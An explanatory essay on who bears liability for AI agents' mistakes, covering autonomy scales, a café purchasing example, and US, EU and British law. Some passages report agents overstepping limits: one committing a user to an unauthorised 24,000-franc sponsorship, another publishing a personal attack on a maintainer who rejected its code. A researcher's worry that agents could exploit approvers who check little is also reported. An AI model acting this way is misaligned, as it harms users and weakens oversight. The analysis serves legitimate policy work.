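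The consumer group Public Citizen made a broader version of this complaint in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), arguing that doctors remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. This is a little unfair to Doctronic, which has at least bought insurance and exempted the Utah service from the $200 minimum cap that applies to its other AI products. Doctronic also lacks the protection from lawsuits that premarket approval gives device makers. The FDA told the Associated Press (2026) in July that it hadn't authorised any AI chatbots.

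### Where acceptance stops

A developer's promise to accept liability for its AI's performance covers less than a patient might expect. If a woman with diabetes loses some of her sight a year after an IDx-DR screening, for example, whether the developer has to pay could depend on what went wrong.

If the software cleared her despite visible damage in the photographs, the promise covers her case. But the maker could reply that the product performed as tested, since it missed about one case in eight in the trial. Accepting liability for a diagnosis could mean paying for every miss, or only for misses that a court would blame on a defect or carelessness. Abramoff's public statements don't make clear which he means, and the difference could decide her case. BYD's parking guarantee, by comparison, specifies the malfunctions it covers and the losses it excludes.

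Clinic staff may instead have used the camera wrongly or entered another patient's photographs. The maker would probably call this misuse and blame the clinic, though the patient could ask why the software accepted the images. Or the software may have correctly recommended a referral, but nobody made the appointment. A promise about the AI's performance wouldn't help her then, because the AI was right. She would have a claim against the clinic, unless she had ignored the referral herself.

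She may also have lost her sight to glaucoma, an eye disease that IDx-DR doesn't check for. A specialist might have noticed it during a full examination. Whether anyone is liable would depend partly on whether the clinic told her that the software checks only for diabetic damage.

The maker's promise doesn't stop the patient from suing her doctor, either. If the promise is a term in the maker's contract with the clinic, the patient isn't a party to it, and a court will decide what the doctor owes her under ordinary malpractice law. Imaging Technology News suggests that a doctor who follows a well-established AI system might avoid liability, while one who disregards it might not, but the court would decide that. The contract matters afterwards, when the doctor asks the maker for reimbursement. If the maker has gone bankrupt or its insurance has run out, the doctor may have to bear the loss.

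The cap and arbitration clause in Doctronic's terms shouldn't bind strangers, who never agreed to them. Doctronic's list includes cyclobenzaprine, a muscle relaxant that can cause drowsiness. If a patient took a renewed prescription, fell asleep at the wheel and hit a cyclist, Utah's agreement would preserve whatever claims the cyclist has. But he would have to persuade a court that Doctronic owed him a duty of care, and Oskowitz's promise to take the risk probably wouldn't give him a right to compensation.

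## Proposed levels for AI agents

Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists the drugs its chatbot may renew and the checks it must make first. General-purpose AI agents have no such list, and researchers have proposed scales of autonomy for them, most with five or six levels. Such scales predate SAE's. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea work.

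Most of the new scales sort agents by the machine's role, the user's role or what an organisation permits, and have little to do with liability. A 2025 proposal, modelled on British law on self-driving cars, does attach liability to its levels.

### Levels that come with progress in AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. The position paper *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) measures progress towards it by grading how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman in its narrow field. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as only "Emerging" general AI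 because it was competent at some tasks, such as short essays, but not at most.

Alongside these grades they describe six levels of autonomy, in which AI is absent, a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an agent. A grammar checker is a tool, because the writer stays in full control and hands over only minor tasks. A consultant does substantial work, but only when asked. An expert leads the work while a person gives guidance, and an agent is fully autonomous.

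More capable AI makes the higher levels possible, and Morris and colleagues think full autonomy will probably require Exceptional AGI or better. They don't think anyone has to use the highest level available. For example, a driving instructor will still want a car with no automation, even when every car could drive itself.

Capability and autonomy are less closely linked for simple jobs. A ten-line script that reorders coffee whenever stock falls below two bags acts without supervision but needs hardly any intelligence.

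### Autonomy as one property among four

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) separates autonomy from three properties that people often confuse with it. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, goal complexity is how difficult its goals can be, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale adapts SAE's levels to agents in general. At A.0, the system can do only what its principal (the person or system directing it) dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything itself in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in the rest. At A.5, nobody oversees it, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider undesirable unless the agent's capabilities and its effects on the world are tightly limited.

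Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each agent a profile of four grades instead of a single rank. The efficacy grade combines the size of an agent's impact with where the agent acts: in a simulation, through people who carry out its suggestions, or directly in the physical world. One model can therefore have very different profiles depending on the tools a developer connects to it. A regulator using the profiles could be strict with an agent that runs a power station and relaxed about an equally autonomous program that plays Go. They list liability among the problems governance has to solve, but none of their four grades depends on it.

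### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision. They define it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, and they name each level after the user's role. To show that capability can stay the same across levels, they imagine a user at each level asking the same agent, with the same model and tools, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

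1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, or summarises a page when she asks.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks, and she can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, asking the user for her expertise and preferences. She can request changes but may not be able to make them herself.
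4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants her to sign off on a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The agent writes the whole report alone. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

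*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts all five of these levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts them for regulated industries and adds a second scale for the reach of an agent's actions. It also points out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so a manager's approval doesn't make a bank transfer easier to undo.

Users can also approve an agent's actions without checking them closely. Feng and colleagues worry that users at Level 4 will lose interest and approve everything, and that an agent with goals of its own could exploit this to gain more freedom. Users may not know their role, either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. The developer might call such users approvers even though they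 check little.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier, which might be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests and then issue a digital certificate that other developers and agents could read. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer that added a tool for editing databases would have to renew it.

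The proposed "assisted evaluation" would remedy a weakness of the SAE levels, which is that no complete set of tests can identify a system's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at Level 5. Otherwise, a person starts by approving or rejecting its actions, then adds advice, then helps more directly, until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level.

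This test is flawed because it measures capability as well as design. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and a shopping agent that never asks for approval gets 80% of its orders right alone and 95% right when a person vets them. The test would place it at Level 4 because it needs an approver to pass, even though its developer designed it to run without one. An unreliable agent could get a certificate that makes it look more closely supervised than it is. A certifier would also have to check what the agent does when nobody is there to help.

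A certificate would also not determine who pays for an agent's mistakes. Two developers could both hold Level 4 certificates even if one pays for every mistake its agent makes and the other pays for none. An insurer might still use the certificate to help set a premium.

### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil proposes to grade its agents. Each agent gets a capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it can do, and an allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, for what it is permitted to do. The allowed level can't exceed the capability level, so a C3 agent can't run above A3. Within that limit, reviewers choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where people are fully in control, the team has to redesign the system.

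One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out the whole job from a general instruction, which makes it C4. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3, but the company allows it only to give advice (A2) because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

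The four scales now look like this:

| Level | AI's role (Morris) | Autonomy gradation (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | User's role (Feng) | Allowed autonomy (ExxonMobil) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None | – | – |
| 1 | Tool | Restricted | Operator | "Hands on" |
| 2 | Consultant | Partial | Collaborator | "Instructions on" |
| 3 | Collaborator | Intermediate | Consultant | "Eyes on" |
| 4 | Expert | High | Approver | "Mind on" |
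| 5 | Agent | Full | Observer | "Mind off" |

The terms can be misleading because "consultant" refers to the machine in the second column and the human in the fourth, and the two uses are one level apart.

ExxonMobil's allowed level is closer to a liability tier than anything in the other three scales. Zheng and colleagues write that it concerns "the level of accountability that an organization is willing to assume", and that no agent should operate above it. But they define each level by what people do while the agent works, and those definitions would still apply if nobody had accepted accountability. ExxonMobil also uses these agents on its own data and wells, so it suffers much of the damage from a mistake and has more reason to be careful than a developer that sells agents to others.

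### Five levels tied to liability

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) attaches liability to a scale for agents directly. Interface is a European think tank, and it produced the policy brief with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The brief sorts agents into five levels using three criteria:

- **Scope.** Does the agent handle narrow, predefined tasks or pursue broad, open-ended goals?
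- **Control.** Who decides when the agent acts, and who decides how?
- **Access.** Does it work in a closed system, in a few approved domains, or on the open web?

Interface prefers these criteria to classifying agents by use, because a general-purpose agent has many uses. It also thinks capability tests are insufficient, because the danger depends partly on how much control the user keeps.

Liability then follows control. At the lowest levels the user directs and oversees the agent, and so bears most of the liability. At the highest levels it moves to the developer, which Interface defines as everyone who built the model, the software around it or its other functions. Courts would use the levels mainly in negligence cases, to judge what each party could have done to prevent the harm. A user who confirmed every step had a chance to catch the mistake, while one who only set a goal could have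 done little more than choose a suitable agent and configure it sensibly.

Interface's brief is inconsistent about Level 3. In the executive summary, responsibility starts moving to developers at Levels 3 and 4, but in the main text, users are still "in charge" at Levels 1 to 3, and liability moves away from them only at Levels 4 and 5. The inconsistency could affect many products, because Interface expects developers to respond to its scheme by favouring Level 3 or 4 agents with built-in controls, such as user approval for payments.

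Courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Interface thinks agents at Levels 1 to 3 are too limited to qualify, and that whether Level 4 agents qualify depends on how well built-in checks reduce the risk. Level 5 agents might qualify because they have very open-ended access and people have fewer chances to intervene.

This argument is weaker than the one about control. Dynamite is dangerous whoever handles it, but an agent that can act freely on the web may do nothing riskier than compare prices. A legislature that wanted strict liability for dangerous agents would do better to consider what an agent can damage, which is closer to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy than to autonomy. A better argument for strict liability at Level 5 is that victims would struggle to prove carelessness when neither the user nor the developer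 chose the harmful step. Interface mentions this advantage of strict liability in general but makes little use of it here.

Interface also warns against applying its own principle too literally. If less control always meant less liability, users could release highly autonomous agents carelessly and let the developer pay. Interface wants a system that leaves "neither party fully off the hook". Users would have to choose and oversee agents carefully, and developers would have to build in oversight and publish safety information. Interface adds that users of agents need to be more careful than users of British self-driving cars, because no authority has approved the agents first.

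The brief defines its levels by scope, control and access and then attaches liability rules to them, so the levels would survive without those rules. It leaves courts, insurers and policymakers to assign the levels, but concedes that how to measure an agent's autonomy is still an open research question.

### Does British law use levels?

Interface presents its proposal as a lesson from Britain. It says the 2018 and 2024 Acts on automated vehicles both "use a classification scheme based on levels of autonomy", and the PDF edition of its brief connects the Acts to SAE Level 3 and above.

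The Law Commissions, whose review led to the 2024 Act, recommended "drawing a clear distinction" between features that only assist drivers and features that are self-driving (*Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, 2022). This creates a single threshold, which some features that fit SAE's definition of Level 3 would not meet.

Interface also gets the phrase "in charge" backwards. To explain why users should be liable at Levels 1 to 3, it says that users are liable under the 2024 Act when they are "in charge" of the vehicle. But under the Act, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the driving while the car drives itself, as Interface correctly explains earlier in the brief.

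British law follows the principle that Interface wants, because it moves responsibility away from people who are no longer controlling the car. But it does this in one step, and only for cars that a minister has authorised. Interface acknowledges that agents have no equivalent authorisation, and asks whether Level 5 agents should need it in some settings. Without it, a judge might have to decide an agent's level after the harm, with each side's experts arguing for a different level.

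### One purchasing agent on every scale

Suppose a café owner tells an agent to keep her café stocked. It tracks what she has left, compares suppliers online, and orders milk, coffee and cups. At first she approves every order. After a month she turns the approvals off and sets a spending limit of $500 a week. The model, the tools and the suppliers stay the same.

The placements below apply each scale's definitions to this invented agent, and some are debatable.

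| What the scale sorts by | Approval of every order | Spending limit only | Does the tier change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards AGI | Set by tests | Set by tests | No |
| AI's role | Level 4, expert | Level 5, agent | Yes |
| Autonomy gradation | A.3 | A.4 | Yes |
| User's role | Level 4, approver | Level 4 or 5 | Depends on what happens at the limit |
| ExxonMobil capability | C4 | C4 | No |
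| ExxonMobil permission | A3 | A4 | Usually |
| Interface's three criteria | Probably Level 3 | Probably Level 4 | Probably |
| Who has accepted liability | Set by the promise | Set by the promise | Only if the promise requires approval |

The capability grades stay the same because the café's agent is no more capable than before. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's gradations fit the change best. An agent that relies on its owner for critical decisions is at A.3, and one that can act alone in certain circumstances, here within a budget, is at A.4. The efficacy grade may rise as well, because the change is similar to their example of going from a financial adviser that can only recommend trades to one that executes them.

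Feng and colleagues' scale may not reflect a change in how often an agent's owner has to approve its orders. A Level 4 agent asks for approval of consequential actions, and the user can decide beforehand which actions those are. If the agent has to ask before spending more than $500, the limit is just another condition for approval, and the agent stays at Level 4 whether the owner approves thirty orders a month or one. If the card is declined at $500 and the agent can't ask the owner for more, it is closer to Level 5. Feng and colleagues also count other AI systems as users, so the approver could be another program, and a supplier that read a Level 4 certificate wouldn't know whether a person had seen the order.

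At ExxonMobil, the agent would normally move from A3 to A4, because the owner now sets limits in advance instead of supervising each purchase. But A3 also allows unapproved actions if someone can reverse them. If every supplier offered free cancellation for a day and the owner checked the orders each evening, the agent might stay at A3, though this wouldn't work for milk that arrives within the hour.

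Under Interface's three criteria, the café agent's narrow job suggests a low level, but its use of the open web suggests a high one. If the owner stops approving orders, only the control criterion changes. If the agent starts at Level 3, Interface's summary and main text conflict over who is responsible for the orders the owner approves. Under the summary, the developer begins to share responsibility for them, while under the main text the owner remains in charge.

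Moving to Level 4 would then reduce her liability just as she removed the main safeguard. Interface warns about this carelessness and argues that she still has a duty to configure the agent sensibly, so a court could ask whether $500 a week was a reasonable limit for a small café. That seems right, but the court would be judging her choice of limit, and knowing that the agent was at Level 4 would hardly help.

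When an owner turns off approvals for the orders her agent places, the effect on its liability-based tier depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer accepts liability for wrong orders whether or not she approved them, the tier stays the same. If the developer accepts liability only for approved orders, the agent drops to a lower tier, even though it moves up on every autonomy scale that reflects the change.

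### Autonomy that varies within a task

A level describes an agent, or at best a setting, but one job can involve several degrees of control. The café's agent might ask the owner which coffee she prefers, choose the milk supplier itself, and accept a year's subscription to paper cups because each monthly payment is within the spending limit.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, think this variation is built into the technology. Two researchers who ask the same agent about climate policy may get different reports, one focused on economics and the other on politics. The agent's results also shape the user's next instruction, which shapes the next result. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that often nobody will be able to work out afterwards what the person and the machine each contributed, and that this undermines liability rules that depend on tracing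 control.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts classify the harmful step instead of the whole agent. The agent's log would show whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harm, and whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions. It would also show whether the agent had taken a high-risk step, such as an irreversible act or a legal commitment, without asking.

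Yao discusses a case reported by the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a way to reach his goal, but he had never authorised it. Yao would ask whether the developer or deployer had built in spending caps and required confirmation for large commitments. Heyneman would bear some fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay.

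Yao's method looks workable for purchases, because each one has a price, a time and a record of whether anyone approved it. Mukherjee and Chang's pessimism is more convincing for research reports and other joint writing. Either view weakens the case for autonomy levels, because a court that has to read the log to classify each step doesn't need a level for the agent as a whole.

A tier defined by liability works better here. If a developer has promised to cover any wrong order, it pays whether the agent was following instructions closely or acting on its own, so nobody has to determine when control shifted. The parties may still disagree about what counts as wrong. American Express compares the purchase with the customer's authenticated request, and a request as vague as Heyneman's would leave a lot of room for dispute.

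### Users who change the settings

The café owner turned off her approvals with one click. A developer doesn't know at the time of sale which settings customers will choose, so a level based on the default settings would soon be wrong for many of them. Feng and colleagues' certificate avoids this error by stating the maximum level, but that makes it least informative about the most adjustable agents.

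Yao treats a switch to autonomous mode as one more event in the log. If the user made an informed and specific choice that suited the risk, she may bear more of the fault for what follows, but she hasn't agreed to everything the agent might do. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had written and published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to blog and hadn't reviewed the post. Yao holds that permission to send messages unsupervised doesn't cover making false accusations about someone, and that a product designed as if it did is defective.

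A promise to pay doesn't solve this problem unless its terms specify which settings it covers. If the developer covers only approved orders, the café owner may lose her protection without noticing, much as a BYD driver loses hers by breaking the rules for using the system. That could leave her worse off than a clumsy autonomy label would. If the developer covers both settings, the tier is stable, but she has less reason to choose a careful limit. The developer could handle this as an insurer would, with a deductible that leaves her to pay, for example, the first $50 of each mistake. It could also charge more for the unsupervised setting, so that she would learn something about the risk before turning it on.

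### Agents with several developers

One company may have trained the model in the café's agent, another may have written the software around it, and a third may have supplied the payment tool. A supplier's own agent may have proposed the subscription to paper cups. Autonomy scales can describe such a combination. Zheng and colleagues grade each component agent in ExxonMobil's data system at C3 and the whole system at C4, because together the agents can pursue a goal that none could manage alone. But the system's overall grade doesn't identify which builder should be held responsible for it.

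Interface would often hold the developers jointly responsible, so that an injured person doesn't have to find out which of them made the mistake. This helps victims but could be harsh on a small firm that wrote one component. It also leaves the companies to divide the loss by contract, and Interface observes that the stronger parties in such negotiations already push legal burdens onto the businesses that deploy AI.

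A tier defined by liability needs only one company to accept liability. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act takes this approach, making one company responsible for each authorised car, however many firms wrote its software. That company can bargain with its suppliers over reimbursement, and a customer such as a café owner never has to read those contracts. When a solvent company accepts liability, this approach is clearly better than any autonomy scale.

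A promise to accept liability helps much less when the company making it is a start-up with no money, or when the model's maker has most of the control and leaves the promise to somebody else. For some agents, nobody will have made this promise. A hobbyist, for example, can assemble an agent from a free model and open-source tools whose makers have accepted no liability. A supplier dealing with that agent could reasonably ask its owner to pay in advance.

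## Who pays today when an AI agent causes harm

When an AI agent makes a mistake, American and European courts decide who pays by applying ordinary contract law, negligence and product liability. Contract terms determine much of the rest. Neither American nor European law assigns liability according to the agent's level of autonomy.

Suppose the café owner's agent can spend up to $500 a week without approval, and it buys $480 of almond milk instead of oat milk. The supplier doesn't take back food, so if the owner notices the wrong cartons, she has lost $480. If nobody notices, a barista makes an "oat" latte for a customer with a nut allergy, who ends up in hospital. The agent made the same mistake in both cases, but the owner and the customer have very different claims.

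### Why the owner has to pay the supplier

The café owner's milk order is almost certainly a valid contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the state law that lets people out of some mistaken contracts, also allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Its official comments treat these programs, which the act calls "electronic agents", as tools whose users are responsible for the results. The drafters thought that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if it did. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act, also recognises these contracts, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The owner told her agent to buy milk and gave it the means to pay, so the order is easy to attribute to her.

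The state act's provision on mistakes fits her case poorly, because it covers errors people make while dealing with someone else's program, and here her own program made the error. The general law of mistake might still help if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was wrong, but $480 of almond milk is a normal order for a café and would have given the supplier little reason to suspect an error.

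Singapore's highest court dealt with a mistaken automated sale in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The exchange's operator reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract. To decide whether the trading firm had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew and intended, because the programs had no knowledge or intentions. The ruling suggests that a café owner whose AI agent places a bad milk order would probably struggle to undo it.

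Businesses also have to answer for what their programs tell customers. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days, which contradicted another page of the site. The airline refused his claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt, and awarded him C$650.88 plus interest and fees.

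The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also involved a chatbot that only gave information, not an agent that makes purchases. Still, the café owner could use the same reasoning if the supplier's chatbot wrongly promised her a refund.

Her bank probably won't refund her either. American law limits what cardholders owe for unauthorised charges, but she authorised the agent to spend up to $500 a week. American Express' promise might cover the milk if the agent was registered and she specified oat milk in her authenticated request.

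### What the developer's terms leave her

The only party left for the owner to sue is the company that built the agent. Because her loss is purely financial, her claim depends mainly on her contract with that company.

The large developers' standard terms give users little recourse. In late 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms both provided the service "as is", without a promise that it would work correctly. Anthropic made users responsible for actions its services took on their behalf, and OpenAI told users to check output before relying on it. OpenAI limited its total liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic set the same limit but counted only six months of payments.

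For someone paying $20 a month, those limits come to $240 for OpenAI and $120 for Anthropic. A customer who lost $480 would therefore recover at most half or a quarter of it, and only after establishing that the company was liable. Few people would pursue a claim for so little. Business plans have their own terms, where caps based on a year's fees are also common.

The terms also differed on indemnity. Anthropic's consumer terms required users to cover claims against the company arising from their use of its services, while OpenAI's required this only of businesses and organisations. Both companies indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that the model's output infringes a copyright, but this wouldn't cover a café's loss from an order of the wrong milk.

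Ordinarily, the buyer pays for an agent's purchasing mistake. The terms set by Wells Fargo, as a bank, and Target, as a shop, lead to the same result. None of these contracts makes liability depend on whether the customer approved the order, how reliable the agent is, or whether the customer could have caught the error.

### The customer never agreed to the terms

The customer in hospital has a much better claim, because he was physically injured and never accepted the developer's terms. A contract can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it, so neither the $100 cap nor any clause making the café owner responsible for her agent's actions affects his claim.

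He would sue the café first, because someone there served almond milk to a customer who had ordered oat. The café can't avoid liability by blaming its agent for ordering the wrong carton, because staff could still have read the label.

A claim against the developer is harder. The injured person would have to show that the developer was careless or sold a defective product, and American courts haven't resolved when software counts as a product. A mother sued Character Technologies, blaming its chatbot for her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

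The division of fault could matter a great deal to him. Suppose he has $60,000 in medical bills and other financial losses, and a jury adds $40,000 for pain and suffering and assigns 80% of the fault to the café and 20% to the developer. In California, defendants who share fault are generally each liable for all the financial losses, but only for their own share of the pain and suffering. If the café has no money or insurance, he can collect $68,000 from the developer, which is the full $60,000 for financial losses plus 20% of the $40,000 for pain and suffering.

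If the developer pays the customer and has an indemnity from the café owner, it can ask her for the money back. The indemnity doesn't reduce what the customer receives, and it may be worthless if the café has closed.

### California bars one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred developers sued over an agent from arguing that the machine was responsible, as Air Canada seemed to argue. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which the governor signed in October 2025, added the rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. Under the text reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

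The bill's author had chatbots in mind. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But the bill's wording also covers agents, and it applies to both the developer and the café owner, who is a user.

AB 316 sets no threshold of autonomy. It defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence its surroundings, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The same rule therefore covers an agent that asks about every carton and one that runs the stockroom alone, and proving how independently either one acted does not help the defense.

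The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law doesn't itself make anyone liable, so the injured customer still has to prove carelessness or a defect. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The developer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent chose almond milk by itself, but a foreseeability defence could have the same effect. The developer can argue that it tested the agent thoroughly and that no reasonable company would have expected this error. For an ordinary shopping mistake, a court should reject that argument fairly easily, because buying the wrong item is the most obvious way for a shopping agent to fail. The argument is harder to reject when an agent does something nobody has seen before, and those are the cases in which people were already most likely to blame the machine's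 autonomy.

### Europe treats the agent as a product

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it free of charge in the course of business. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to bring their national laws into line. Products already on the market before then remain under the 1985 directive.

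The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied to products marketed "after 9 December", while the old law covered only those marketed before that date, so neither covered products marketed on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by moving the start a day earlier.

The café owner gets nothing for her $480 under the new law because it doesn't cover unwanted purchases. It compensates individuals only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. If the mistake had happened in Lyon, she would have to rely on her contract and French law.

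The injured customer has a stronger position than he would in California. He can sue the developer as the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. He must show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his injury. Once he presents a plausible case, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

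Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely. They also presume a defect if the customer shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Its best argument would probably be that an agent that buys the wrong milk is unhelpful but not unsafe.

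Several of the rules matter particularly for agents:

- **Learning.** A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A developer can't treat that ability as a reason why the result isn't its problem.
- **Updates.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. It can't do so if the cause was its own software update, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
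- **Other people's mistakes.** The barista's failure to read the label doesn't reduce what the developer owes the customer. If the customer was careless himself, a court may reduce it.
- **Foreign developers.** If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.
- **Contracts.** No contract term can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

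The developer can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Because the standard is general knowledge, a company can't use this defence if it missed the defect by failing to run a well-known test. Developers of agents will probably rely on the defence often, since researchers still can't fully predict or explain what large AI models do, but countries can remove it for particular kinds of product.

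The directive is aimed at makers and suppliers, and the café only uses the agent. The café would count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the agent, or if it substantially modified the agent and supplied it to others. Changing the spending limit shouldn't count as a substantial modification. The directive also doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for any defect the software causes in that product.

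The customer's claim against the café would depend on national negligence law. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and formally withdrew it later that year. The EU therefore has common rules for suing the company that made an agent, but not for suing a business that used it carelessly.

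### Who insures the agent

A small café couldn't easily pay a $100,000 judgment, so the customer's compensation may depend on the café's insurance. General liability policies normally cover injuries to customers and contain no terms about AI. This used to favour the café, since an insurer couldn't refuse to pay merely because software was involved.

Insurers have started to change the wording of their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. If the café's policy contained the Verisk clause, its insurer could refuse the claim because an AI agent had chosen the milk. The café would reply that the injury arose from a barista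 who didn't read a label. A court might well agree with the café, but the customer would have to wait for the ruling.

Specialist insurers sell some of the missing cover. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability insurance in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays when a system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It wouldn't cover one wrong carton from an agent that still performs as well as it did when assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with safety standards and audits.

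If an insurer covers only a decline in an AI agent's performance, whoever was already paying for the agent's ordinary errors keeps paying for them. This makes commercial sense, because the rate of ordinary errors is predictable and a business can include their cost in its prices. But an ordinary error injured the customer with the allergy, so he can't rely on such a policy to cover his injury.

### Should lack of control be an excuse?

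Interface would move liability away from users as their control over an agent decreases, though it worries that some users would then become careless.

Under the traditional law of agency, a person's liability for what an agent does depends partly on how much control she has over it. The legal scholar Matthew Oliver warns that if courts applied this law to AI, people who run AI programs could "avoid liability by failing to control" them (quoted in Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). For instance, a developer could leave out a confirmation screen.

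Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A court might ask who had seen the safety tests, who could change the agent's design or settings, and who could afford to do more. That would usually put more of the burden on the developer, which knows how often its agent confuses similar products and could make it check for allergens. The owner would still bear some of the burden because she could have left the approvals on.

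This is a better basis than control at the moment of the mistake, because a company can't escape liability by giving up control. The part about resources is less convincing. A rich company may be able to pay for an injury it could have done little to prevent, and making it pay is then closer to insurance than to responsibility.

Kolt also draws on agency law, under which American courts can hold an employer liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent. He suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The café owner's decision to stop approving orders would then matter even though she had no part in buying the almond milk. But the traditional rule covers only foreseeable harm, a limit that AB 316 leaves in place, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits software whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

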